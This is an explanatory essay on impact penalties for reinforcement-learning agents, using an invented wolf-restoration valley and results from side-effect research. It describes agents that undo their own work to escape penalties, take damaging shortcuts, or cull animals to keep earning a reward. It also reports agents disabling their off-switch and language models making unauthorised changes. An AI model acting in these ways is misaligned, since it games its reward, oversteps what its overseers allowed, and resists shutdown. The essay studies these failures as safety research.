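# Telling intended change from side effects when an AI's task is to restore an ecosystem

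## What does an impact penalty measure, and why is restoration a hard case for it?

An impact penalty is meant to keep an AI agent from causing collateral damage. Designers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually learns to maximize the total. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the agent has no incentive to avoid damaging anything else. The designer therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent changes the world, with larger penalties for bigger changes.

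An impact penalty suits a small task in surroundings that people want to keep as they are. In ecological restoration, however, someone who asks an agent to bring wolves back to a valley wants the valley to change, so a penalty on change penalizes what that person asked for. It is an open question whether a designer can separate the changes a conservation project is meant to produce from the damage it does along the way, and the answer depends about as much on ecology as on machine learning.

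### The vase and the omelette

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the side-effects problem with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as fast as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. If rewarded only for the task, both agents would permanently break something. The broken vase is an unnecessary by-product, because the first agent could walk around it and lose only a little time, whereas breaking the eggs is a necessary means to the intended effect, the omelette.

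The designer can't simply forbid every step that makes the starting state unreachable, because the agent could then never break eggs to make an omelette, however valuable the omelette was.

The designer also can't simply list everything the agent must leave alone. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could complete such a list, because even a robot moving a box could do many kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) had the same worry about much more powerful systems in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The goal of curing a person's cancer is compatible with killing her, so the designer has to rule out killing, then imprisoning people, then reducing their happiness or liberty, and the list must grow with the system's power. A general penalty for disturbance would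 make the list unnecessary. It might also transfer between tasks, since a cleaning robot and a painting robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Side effects are a practical problem for current software agents too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change. To count these cases, the researchers had to specify which changes the user's request covered in each task. This is feasible for an inbox, but it is hard to imagine specifying every change that a request to restore a valley would cover.

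### The formula

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that takes in most of the proposals. In plain words it reads:

**reward = task reward − λ × deviation(actual state, baseline)**

The AI receives the task reward for doing what the designer asked. The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares with the actual state. A deviation measure turns the difference between them into a number, and the penalty weight, λ, sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward.

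Researchers have mostly used three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent skipped only its latest action.

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that it gives the agent an incentive to resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. Researchers call this interference. The inaction baseline removes that incentive because it includes whatever would have happened anyway. The stepwise version assesses one action at a time, so on its own it misses slow effects. Krakovna and colleagues therefore combine it with inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows if the agent does nothing from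 that point on. They compare a forecast from the actual state with one from the baseline.

For the deviation measure, a designer could just add up everything that differs. Krakovna and colleagues propose something subtler, relative reachability. Write R(x; s) for how readily the agent can get from state x to state s. The deviation is then the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0).

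The agent is penalized for the futures it has made unreachable. This penalty grows with the damage. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. A related measure, attainable utility preservation, averages how much the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals someone might give it has changed, up or down.

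The agent breaks the vase if the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, and does nothing useful if it is too large. When Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) raised the weight in one of their tests in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent first grew more cautious and then stopped moving.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) describes the aim as getting agents to minimise effects "unrelated to their main objectives", but the deviation term does not refer to the objective. It compares two states of the world, so broken eggs count as damage just as a broken vase does. The agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, and goes around the vase because the reward for saving a few seconds does not. The formula therefore separates intended from unintended effects only by whether the reward exceeds the penalty, which works only while both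 are set at the right levels.

Impact penalties sometimes prevent even very small repairs. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested agents in a house with a battery-powered toy train. In the harder version of the test, an agent that follows only the specified reward lets the train run out of power instead of putting in a battery. Two agents with impact penalties, one based on deviation and one on reachability, did no better, because both penalties counted putting in the battery as a side effect.

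### Rewilding, and an invented valley

Rewilding is a kind of ecological restoration that brings back natural processes and then reduces human control. Definitions differ a good deal, but Carver, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), reviewing ten years of argument about the word in *Rewilding*, find broad agreement that the aim is a self-sustaining environment with working ecological functions rather than a fixed list of species, often with large animals in a central role.

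Trophic rewilding is the form of rewilding that works through the food web ("trophic" means to do with feeding). Svenning, Buitenwerf and Le Roux (2024), in *Trophic rewilding as a restoration approach under emerging novel biosphere conditions*, define it as introducing species to restore the effects that animals high in the food web have on everything below them. People hope this will set off a trophic cascade, in which effects pass down the web, so that more predators lead to fewer herbivores and therefore more plants. Predators can start a cascade by killing prey or by frightening it away from places where it used to feed, and according to *Mammal Community Responses to Increasing Puma Activity in a Suburban Preserve* the fear may matter more than the killing. Ecologists dispute how large these cascades are in real landscapes, and *Do Wolves Protect Forests?*, on the return of wolves to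 northern Wisconsin, reports mixed evidence.

We can do the calculations for an invented valley described by three numbers: how many wolves it has, how many elk it has, and what percentage of the ground willow covers. An agent's task is to return wolves so that the willow recovers. The valley stays as it is if nobody acts, and settles into a new state if the agent releases wolves. The figures are made up, and the cascade from wolves to elk to willow is much simpler than any real one.

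| | Left alone | After the wolf release | Change | Divided by | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Elk | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| Willow cover | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 100 points | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | | 1.6 |

Each year the deviation is 1.6, so the agent loses 1.6 × λ. The starting-state and inaction baselines give the same penalty here because this valley would not have changed by itself. The stepwise baseline gives a different result because, once the wolves have settled in, they would still be there if the agent skipped its latest action.

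This sum is much cruder than relative reachability, but anyone can check it by hand, and it makes one weakness easy to see, which is that the total depends on divisors the designer chooses. If the designer had divided the wolves by 1,000, as for the elk, the total would have been 0.62 with no difference in the valley. Amodei and colleagues warned about this sensitivity with the example of a spinning fan, which may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one depending on how the designer represents it.

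### What makes restoration hard

The most obvious difficulty is that the goal is itself a large change. Suppose the agent carelessly flattens half the valley's willow while building the release pens, reducing willow cover from 10% to 5%. That adds 0.05 to the deviation. The successful restoration adds 1.6, or 32 times as much, all of it either an intended result or a means of achieving one. A penalty based on size alone would therefore wrongly rank the restoration as worse than the damage to the willow.

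Restoration conflicts with the assumption behind impact penalties, which is a deeper problem than a poor choice of divisors. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Lindner and colleagues likewise trace the use of impact penalties to the assumption that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves. That assumption is reasonable for a room with a vase in it, but people restore a valley because they think its current state is wrong.

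This is easy to miss because "baseline" has more than one meaning. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that in the side-effects literature a baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of performance. Conservationists often use the word for something nearer to a standard. Svenning and colleagues, for example, warn of "shifting baselines", the risk of restoring an ecosystem towards a recent state that was already degraded. The condition that a restoration takes as its target or yardstick is better called the reference state. One definition of rewilding, quoted in *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity*, also uses a counterfactual, since it says the restored ecosystem should hold the "biota that would have been present had the disturbance not occurred". That counterfactual removes past human damage, whereas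 an inaction baseline leaves the damage in place and removes only the agent, so in the valley the state with no wolves has a deviation of zero.

People also want the change to spread and sustain itself. A robot moving a box is finished once the box has moved, but wolves breed, and their young may cross the ridge into the next valley. Svenning and colleagues list as an advantage of trophic rewilding that it can scale up as animal populations grow and expand. They describe the approach as open-ended, with no fixed composition that an ecosystem should reach and keep. Under an inaction baseline, an agent that reintroduced wolves would therefore be penalized every year, even if it took no further action, and the penalty would rise if the wolves did well. A restoration that faded after two seasons would incur a smaller penalty than one that lasted.

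The agent's own act is to release wolves, but the project's purpose is to restore the willow, which happens two causal steps later and perhaps years afterward. Lindner and colleagues observe that designers usually reward completing a task, even though its consequences are often the reason for doing it, and that no designer can assign a reward to every consequence in any but simple tasks. If the task reward in the valley covers established wolves but omits the willow, the willow's recovery brings the agent no reward and a penalty of 0.2 × λ a year. Under some baselines, such an agent can even gain by undoing its own work after collecting the reward, which researchers call offsetting.

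For now, the question is how to score such an agent before anyone builds one. Researchers do use reinforcement learning in conservation, but for narrower decisions. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), a simulated manager sets catch limits for a simulated fish stock, and *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to systematic conservation planning.

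The evidence on impact penalties also comes mainly from small simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues tested theirs on grids with a handful of objects, which they call "simplistic" and defend as a proof of concept. Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a set of game levels built on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. These levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids, and on some of them new cells appear at random. An agent with the attainable-utility penalty earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. A cruder penalty, roughly a count of the cells that differed from the start, is the most similar to the sum in the valley. It limited side effects well on levels where nothing moved by itself, but on levels with random growth the agent wandered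 erratically and usually earned nothing.

The 111% is a good result, and SafeLife tasks do require change, since the agent has to build grey patterns or clear away red ones. But the experimenters scored side effects only on the green cells, which the task reward ignored, so colour already separated intended change from damage. An elk count doesn't separate them, because a fall from 1,000 to 600 looks the same whether wolves or a careless contractor caused it.

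## Why would an agent undo the restoration it was asked to make?

An agent has a motive for offsetting, or undoing its own earlier effects, when it receives its reward only once but pays a penalty for every year in which the world differs from the baseline. It may then score best by finishing the task and reversing it. (A biodiversity offset, in conservation, is something else: it compensates for damage in one place with gains in another.)

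### Ten years in the valley

Suppose that releasing wolves is the only way to bring back the willow in the invented valley, and that the valley changes as soon as the wolves arrive and changes back as soon as they leave. The agent receives a one-time task reward of 10 when willow covers 30% of the ground. The designer uses the inaction baseline, sets λ to 1 and adds up the agent's score over ten years.

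Each year with wolves costs the agent the full deviation of 1.6, and it has three plans to choose from:

- If it releases the wolves and keeps them, it scores 10 − (10 × 1.6) = −6.
- If it releases them and removes them after a year, it scores 10 − 1.6 = 8.4.
- If it does nothing, it scores 0.

So the agent brings in the wolves, collects the reward and takes them out again. It keeps the reward even after the willow disappears, and keeping the wolves would add only penalties from the second year on, 14.4 in all. Leaving the wolves in place, as the designer wanted, therefore scores lowest, below doing nothing.

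The obvious remedy is a smaller λ, but it doesn't work:

| λ | Release and keep | Release, then remove | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 9.84 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 7 | −102 | −1.2 | 0 |

Once the agent has released the wolves, removing them scores 14.4 × λ higher than keeping them, where λ is the penalty weight, so the agent prefers to remove them for any positive λ. If λ is above 6.25, it does nothing. No penalty weight makes it release the wolves and prefer to leave them there. The problem doesn't arise when an agent makes an omelette, because broken eggs can't be restored. The agent makes the omelette if the reward exceeds the penalty, and it can't undo the change afterwards. A reversible change, such as releasing wolves, gives the agent a new reason to reverse it every year.

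The sum leaves out the work of removing the wolves. If that work reduced the agent's reward by more than 14.4 × λ, the agent would leave them alone. A designer could therefore discourage removal by combining a small λ with a task that is hard to reverse, but a small λ also weakens the protection against real damage. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for the half of the willow that the agent flattened while building its pens would be 0.005 a year. The motive to remove the wolves also grows with the horizon, since each further year with wolves adds 1.6 × λ to the penalty, while the agent does the work of removal only once.

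### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a simulated agent. In a small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase breaks. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode then continues until its twentieth step. The researchers wanted the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. They kept a separate performance score that the agent never saw, in which 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant taking the vase off and then putting it back on the belt to break.

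An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the task itself was easy. The trouble came from the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In that baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a lasting deviation, just as a valley with wolves is.

The researchers tried each baseline with several deviation measures, which differed in two ways. A *discounted* measure rates a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while an *undiscounted* one counts only whether the agent can get there at all. Some measures count only losses, meaning things the agent has made harder to reach or achieve, while others count gains as well. The results below are for the inaction baseline, averaged over 20 random seeds.

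| Deviation measure | Discounted? | What counts | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability of the baseline | Yes | Losses | Put the vase back |
| Unreachability of the baseline | No | Losses | Left it off |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Losses | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Losses and gains | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability | No | Losses | Left it off |
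| Relative reachability | No | Losses and gains | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Losses | Sometimes left it off |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Losses and gains | Put the vase back |

The researchers suspect that the one mixed result reflects a learning process that had not settled. For every combination, they tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and reported the best result. A score of 0 therefore means that none of those weights fixed the problem, as the arithmetic in the valley predicts.

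The two undiscounted, losses-only measures avoided this problem because the agent can still put the vase back on the belt and let it break after saving it. It has therefore lost no option that it would have had in the baseline world, so the penalty is zero and there is nothing to offset. Discounting creates a penalty because the broken vase is now several steps away and counts as slightly less reachable. Counting gains also creates one, since the agent can now reach states with an intact vase that are out of reach in the baseline.

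An undiscounted, losses-only measure looks promising for the valley because it would not penalize the agent for the wolves as long as it could still remove them and get the old valley back. If the change became permanent, the measure would penalize it, but by then the agent couldn't undo it.

However, the measure would also not penalize the agent for flattening willow that can regrow. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that penalizing reversible damage as well requires a different baseline. They also tested whether an agent would disable its own off-switch. Losses-only relative reachability with the inaction baseline did not stop it, because staying switched on removes no options. Versions that also counted gains prevented this. But the researchers concede that counting gains can do more to impede desirable change, which is the purpose of a restoration.

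With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt under every measure, because the vase was intact at the start. That result doesn't carry over to the wolves. The valley has none at the start, so this baseline gives the same −6 and 8.4 as before. It can protect a project that prevents a loss, such as guarding the last willows, but not one that brings back something already gone. It also gives the agent a motive for interference.

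### Charging for each action once

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to deal with offsetting. Their example is a robot that earns a reward for rescuing items that somebody has thrown away by mistake. Under the inaction baseline, the robot might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. Under the stepwise baseline it has no such motive, because it pays for the rescue only once. With the attainable-utility measure, the penalty for an action *a* in state *s*, before scaling, is

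**Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|**

where each Q is the most the agent could still achieve on one of the measure's other goals, and the sum runs over all of them. Doing nothing therefore always costs zero.

Releasing the wolves changes the valley by 1.6 in the year it happens. From the second year on, the wolves are part of the baseline and add no further penalty. An agent that keeps them now scores 10 − 1.6 = 8.4. If it removes them, the removal changes the valley by another 1.6, and the score falls to 6.8. The agent no longer has a motive to undo the restoration, and the penalty slightly discourages removal. This holds for every λ between 0 and 6.25.

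Experiments support this. Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds, changing one design choice at a time. Their agent with the stepwise baseline achieved the best outcome in all five. An otherwise identical agent with the inaction baseline failed only the one where it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, every deviation measure passed the vase test when combined with the stepwise baseline. The two teams used nearly the same toy world, so this is closer to one result than two, but the reason for it is clear enough that it would be surprising if it failed elsewhere.

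Designers still choose the stepwise baseline for this reason. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because the inaction baseline can keep accumulating penalties for the same behaviour. A stepwise penalty applies only once to each change, but it still applies to changes that people want, so something else in the score has to outweigh it. The paper's experiments show this using an old Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save someone trapped inside. In one of the simulated worlds, an agent with a task reward and a stepwise penalty, but no reward for helping people, left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued 0.3% of the people. With a reward for helping, it rescued 99.8%.

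### Forecasts for slow effects

The valley changes instantly in this example, but the elk could instead decline and the willow spread over several years. In that case, the plain stepwise comparison would register only the 20 additional wolves in the year of the release, a deviation of 1.0. The agent would never be penalized for the remaining 0.6, because by the time the elk declined, they would do so even if the agent skipped its latest action.

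That would suit the restorer here, but the same gap leaves every harm that takes time to appear unpenalized. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Inaction rollouts close this gap by penalizing the agent for the forecast difference as soon as it acts. For the wolves, the forecasts with and without the release eventually differ by the full 1.6.

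Turner and colleagues show how much a short forecast can miss, using the example of an agent that disables its off-switch shortly before a shutdown. The penalty before scaling is 1 if the agent looks only one step ahead, but 1/(1 − γ) if it compares its situation with the shutdown itself, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Their experiments used a γ of 0.996, which makes the second penalty 250.

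They compared the two forecasts at a single point, nine steps into the episode. This is easy to compute, but a nine-year forecast would miss anything that happens in the tenth year. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps, with less weight on the distant ones. Both versions need a model that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing. The researchers have such a model for a grid world, but they are unlikely to have one for a real valley.

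Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) extends this concern to any multi-step task that causes harm if interrupted. A wolf reintroduction may well be such a task. If the agent does nothing while the wolves are in a release pen, they starve, and the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize their starvation.

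### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the more basic drawback. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Closing the door later doesn't remove the penalty. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason left to prevent the damage. The inaction baseline works better here because it compares the house with one in which the agent never opened the door and the vase still stands. This gives the agent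 a reason to close the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a blog post by Victoria Krakovna, adds a worse case. An agent is driving along a straight road towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing, and once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed by default. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. From then on, running the red light is the default, and stopping would probably bring a further penalty because it changes what would otherwise happen. So the stepwise baseline can penalize repair as well as remove the motive for it.

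### Sheep and guard dogs

Both failures can occur in the valley at once. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 500 sheep graze at its lower end and that the wolves would keep the flock at 400 from the second year on. Guard dogs would prevent the losses, but the ranchers will accept dogs only once there are wolves about. The loss of 100 sheep, divided by 500, adds 0.2 to the deviation. The dogs don't add to the deviation, and the agent gives up nothing by using them.

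| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Release wolves and keep them, no dogs | −7.8 | 8.2 |
| Release wolves and keep them, add dogs | −6 | 8.0 |
| Release wolves, remove them after a year | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The designer wants the second plan. Under the inaction baseline, the dogs are worth having because they reduce the agent's penalty by 0.2 a year for nine years. But removing the wolves also saves the sheep and avoids the other 14.4 in penalties, so the agent's incentive to protect the flock leads it to reverse the restoration instead.

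Under the stepwise baseline, the agent leaves the wolves in place and the sheep unprotected. It receives a penalty of 1.8 when it releases the wolves, because the forecast includes no dogs. If it then provides dogs, it changes the default outcome by 100 sheep and receives another penalty of 0.2. If the measure counted only losses, the dogs would not affect the score, and even a small cost of buying them would be enough for the agent to decide against it.

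On these numbers, the stepwise baseline is clearly better. Its best plan falls short of the designer's by 100 sheep, while the best plan under the inaction baseline leaves no restoration at all. But if the forecast livestock losses weighed 9 instead of 0.2, the stepwise penalty for releasing the wolves would be 10.6, which is more than the reward. The agent would then never release them, even though dogs would have prevented every loss. Lindner and colleagues point out that this kind of forecast leaves out the agent's later actions. They suggest forecasting what the agent will actually do next, instead of assuming that it stops.

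The order of events also matters. If the ranchers took the dogs before the release, the forecast would already include them, and the release would cost only 1.6. The agent would score 8.4, better than any plan in the table's right-hand column. A stepwise penalty with rollouts therefore rewards precautions the agent takes in advance, but not repairs it makes afterwards. In the door example, the agent can only make repairs afterwards, because it can't close the door until it has opened it.

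### Which effects should an agent undo?

Closing the door is also offsetting, because the agent reverses its own earlier action, just as the other agent did when it put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the objective. The vase agent's task was to save the vase, so it shouldn't undo the rescue. Opening the door only helped the shopping agent get to the shop, and many effects of leaving it open have nothing to do with shopping, so that agent should close it. More generally, Lindner and colleagues argue that offsetting is desirable for states that were instrumental to the task but undesirable for consequences of completing it.

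Some effects in the valley are easy to sort this way. The willow's recovery is the objective, so the agent should leave it alone. The release pens were only a means to that end, so it should take them down. It should also prevent the livestock losses, which are a by-product.

The rule is harder to apply to the wolves. They are the means of restoring the willow, so a literal reading lets the agent remove them once the willow reaches 30%. But unlike the door, which stops being useful once the agent is outside, the wolves are still needed, because a restored ecosystem continues to depend on what restored it. For a restoration, the rule would have to cover only means that are no longer needed for the goal, and applying it would require knowing how the valley works.

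An agent can also offset undesirably without reversing its own act. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style page on AI alignment, imagines an AI that cures cancer with as little impact as possible. It leaves the cure in place and then kills enough people to hold the annual death statistics steady. A milder version could happen in the valley. Suppose that the law forbids the agent to remove wolves, and that λ is 0.5. Under the inaction baseline, keeping the wolves and leaving the rest of the valley alone scores 2. But from the second year on, the agent could truck in enough elk to hold the herd at 1,000. The elk would eat the willow back down to 10%, cancelling the restoration without breaking the law. Only the wolves would then count as a deviation, and the score would rise to 10 − 0.8 − 4.5 = 4.7.

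The two kinds of offsetting can be roughly told apart by timing. Naiff and Goel suggest that some short-term offsetting is desirable, since an agent should clean up the temporary effects of its work, but that reversing an old change may do severe harm because people and other agents have made decisions that rely on it. As a compromise, they consider having the agent plan over a fixed window and compare the result with doing nothing during that window. The agent could still offset effects within the window, and it would miss any that arrived later. This works for a door, which people open and close within a minute. In a restoration, the effects to keep and the effects to repair can both take years to appear, so a window long enough for the guard dogs is also long enough for the agent to remove the wolves.

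Vika instead proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent succeeds, as marked by a task reward. In the valley, the agent receives the reward in the first year, so the baseline includes wolves from then on. Keeping them now scores 8.4, while removing them scores −6 because the valley would deviate from the new baseline for nine years. This swaps the two original scores. Before the reward arrives, the agent still has a reason to undo its side effects. With a forecast at the restart, the designer could also penalize the agent for future livestock losses, which would give it a reason to provide the dogs before then.

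The proposal depends on rewards being rare, because rewarding partial progress as well would restart the baseline each time. It suits quick tasks best. If the willow took eight years to recover, the agent would lose 8 of its 10 points for the wolves alone before the restart, and could easily lose the rest for the falling elk count.

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues called offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and asked for a new baseline that would prevent undesirable offsetting but allow the desirable kind. A baseline probably can't do this alone. The inaction baseline permits both kinds and the stepwise baseline discourages both, because neither contains information about the task's purpose. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed putting that information into the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the goal holds.

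## Can the reward protect the intended change?

A designer can change the task reward instead of the impact penalty. They can make the reward large enough to outweigh the penalty, or give it every year that the restoration lasts.

### Outweighing the penalty

Raising the reward has the same effect as lowering λ, because the agent's choice depends only on their ratio. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious way to find a good ratio, which is to set λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. They don't consider this safe, because nobody knows the right value in advance, so nobody knows how small the steps should be. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the safe settings and reach a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size.

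There may also be no safe setting. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had acted, which could affect economic policy or later AI development. An AI that foresaw this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

Restoration makes the problem worse because it needs a large impact to succeed. Suppose the designer of the invented valley gives a single reward of 10 and uses the stepwise baseline with rollouts, which penalizes the agent once for the deviation of 1.6 and gives it no incentive to undo its work. A careful release succeeds 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 9. Building the pens on the willow flats would raise the chance of success to 95%, but it would flatten half the willow and add 0.05 to the deviation. For simplicity, the full penalty applies even if the release fails.

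- The careful release scores 9 − 1.6λ.
- The careless release scores 9.5 − 1.65λ.
- Doing nothing scores 0.

The agent prefers the careful release to the careless one only if λ is above 10. But once λ passes about 5.8, it prefers doing nothing to either release. So there is no λ at which it restores the valley carefully. A designer who started with a high λ and lowered it would see the agent first do nothing and then choose the careless release, which flattens the willow.

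A larger reward doesn't help here, because the shortcut makes success more likely and so its value grows with the reward. If success were worth 100 points, the two limits would be 100 and 58. A larger reward would help if the shortcut only saved the agent effort, because that saving wouldn't grow with the reward.

If the reward and the shortcut stay the same but the job requires a deviation of only 0.1, such as taking down an old fence, the agent works carefully at any λ between 10 and 90. This range narrows as the intended change gets larger, and eventually no value of λ makes the agent work carefully.

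With a low λ, the agent would also accept side effects much worse than flattened willow. At a λ of 2, the careless release scores 6.2, so the agent would accept a further deviation of up to 3.1, nearly twice that of the restoration itself, before it preferred to do nothing. If the wolves could settle only after the agent had removed all 500 sheep, it would remove the sheep, because doing so would add only 1.0 to the deviation.

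In a simulator, a designer can at least search for the right weight. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and chose the highest at which the agent still completed its task. Their method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but the weight plays the same part as λ. In a puzzle where boxes stood between the agent and two coins, the ordinary agent pushed two boxes into places from which they could never be moved, and the agent with the tuned weight pushed none. But that agent trained for a million episodes, and a designer can't run practice episodes in a real valley. The same rule would also pick the wrong behaviour in the example above, because the highest λ at which the agent still releases wolves leads to the careless release.

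Lindner and colleagues describe a case in which the weight λ fails for a different reason. An AI runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of its waste. It therefore favours a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that gives off a larger mass of something harmless, such as oxygen. With a high λ the AI shuts the plant down, and a lower one risks toxic waste. Changing λ doesn't solve the problem because it scales the penalty for all waste equally, whether or not the waste is toxic.

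### Paying for every year the goal holds

The valley agent of the last section undid its work because it had already collected its reward and could only incur penalties from then on. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding it in every state in which the task is complete. In their conveyor belt example, the agent would receive 1 at every step while the vase was intact and 0 otherwise. They would keep the inaction baseline, so that the agent still had a reason to clean up after itself, and rely on the reward to identify the effects it should not undo. They concede that a reward can't list everything an agent should not do. But they think it reasonable to expect the reward to specify which effects belong to the task, because that is part of specifying what the agent should do.

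Suppose the designer rewards the agent for each year in which willow covers 30% of the ground in the valley, with λ at 1 and the valley again changing at once. If the reward is 2 points a year, keeping the wolves for ten years scores 10 × (2 − 1.6) = 4, and removing them after a year scores 0.4. The table adds the sheep and guard dogs from the last section, where the ranchers lose 100 sheep to the wolves from the second year on unless the agent provides dogs.

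| Plan | 1.5 points a year | 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release wolves and keep them, no dogs | −2.8 | 2.2 |
| Release wolves and keep them, add dogs | −1 | 4 |
| Release wolves, remove them after a year | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With a reward of 2 points a year, the agent picks the plan the designer wanted, which it did not do under either baseline when the reward was given only once. It keeps the wolves because they add more to its score than they take away, and it buys the dogs because the inaction baseline still penalizes it for lost sheep. It also no longer benefits from trucking in elk to eat the willow, since it would lose the yearly reward along with the willow.

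At a reward of 1.5 points a year, the agent does nothing. The yearly reward has to exceed the yearly penalty, which is 1.6 × λ here, so the designer has to know roughly how large the intended change will be. Setting the reward is easier in one respect, because the threshold is the same for ten years as for fifty, whereas with a single reward the motive to remove the wolves grew every year.

That holds only if the willow recovers at once. If recovery takes eight years and only the wolves count as a deviation until then, the agent's penalties over ten years total 8 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.6 = 11.2. It receives only two yearly rewards in that time, so each would have to exceed 5.6 to outweigh the penalties. The designer could instead give the agent a longer horizon, but at 2 points a year, the total reward would exceed the total penalty only after more than 28 years. If the agent also discounted each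 further year by 5%, the reward would never exceed the penalty, however long the project ran.

### What a yearly payment encourages

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this scheme. One is that a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore harmful side effects of the completed task.

The guard dogs show that this needn't happen when the harm is easy to prevent. The problem arises when harm helps the agent keep earning its reward. In the slow valley, with a reward of just over 5.6, the agent has already incurred the penalties of the long wait by the ninth year, and each further year with willow at 30% brings it about 4 points after the penalty. If a dry summer then threatens to push the willow below 30%, shooting the remaining 600 elk would protect it and add only 0.6 to the deviation, so the agent shoots them. The wolves then starve, which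 lowers the penalty by 1.0, because the baseline has no wolves.

The designer could rule this out by giving the reward only while wolves, elk and willow are all within agreed ranges. This is in the spirit of Krakovna and colleagues' proposal, since a living predator population is plainly part of the task. But a full list of such conditions, which may be feasible for a vase on a belt, is hardly feasible for a valley, because it would have to cover everything the agent might sacrifice for the reward, over decades, in a system that nobody fully understands.

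Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state. Restoration is a clear case, because its supporters often want it to remain open-ended. The designer invented the 30% line, and it can leave the agent worse off when the restoration goes better than planned. Suppose the result is 30 wolves, 400 elk and 45% willow. The deviation is now 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.35 = 2.45, but the reward is still 2, so the agent has a reason to cull the wolves until the willow falls back towards 30%.

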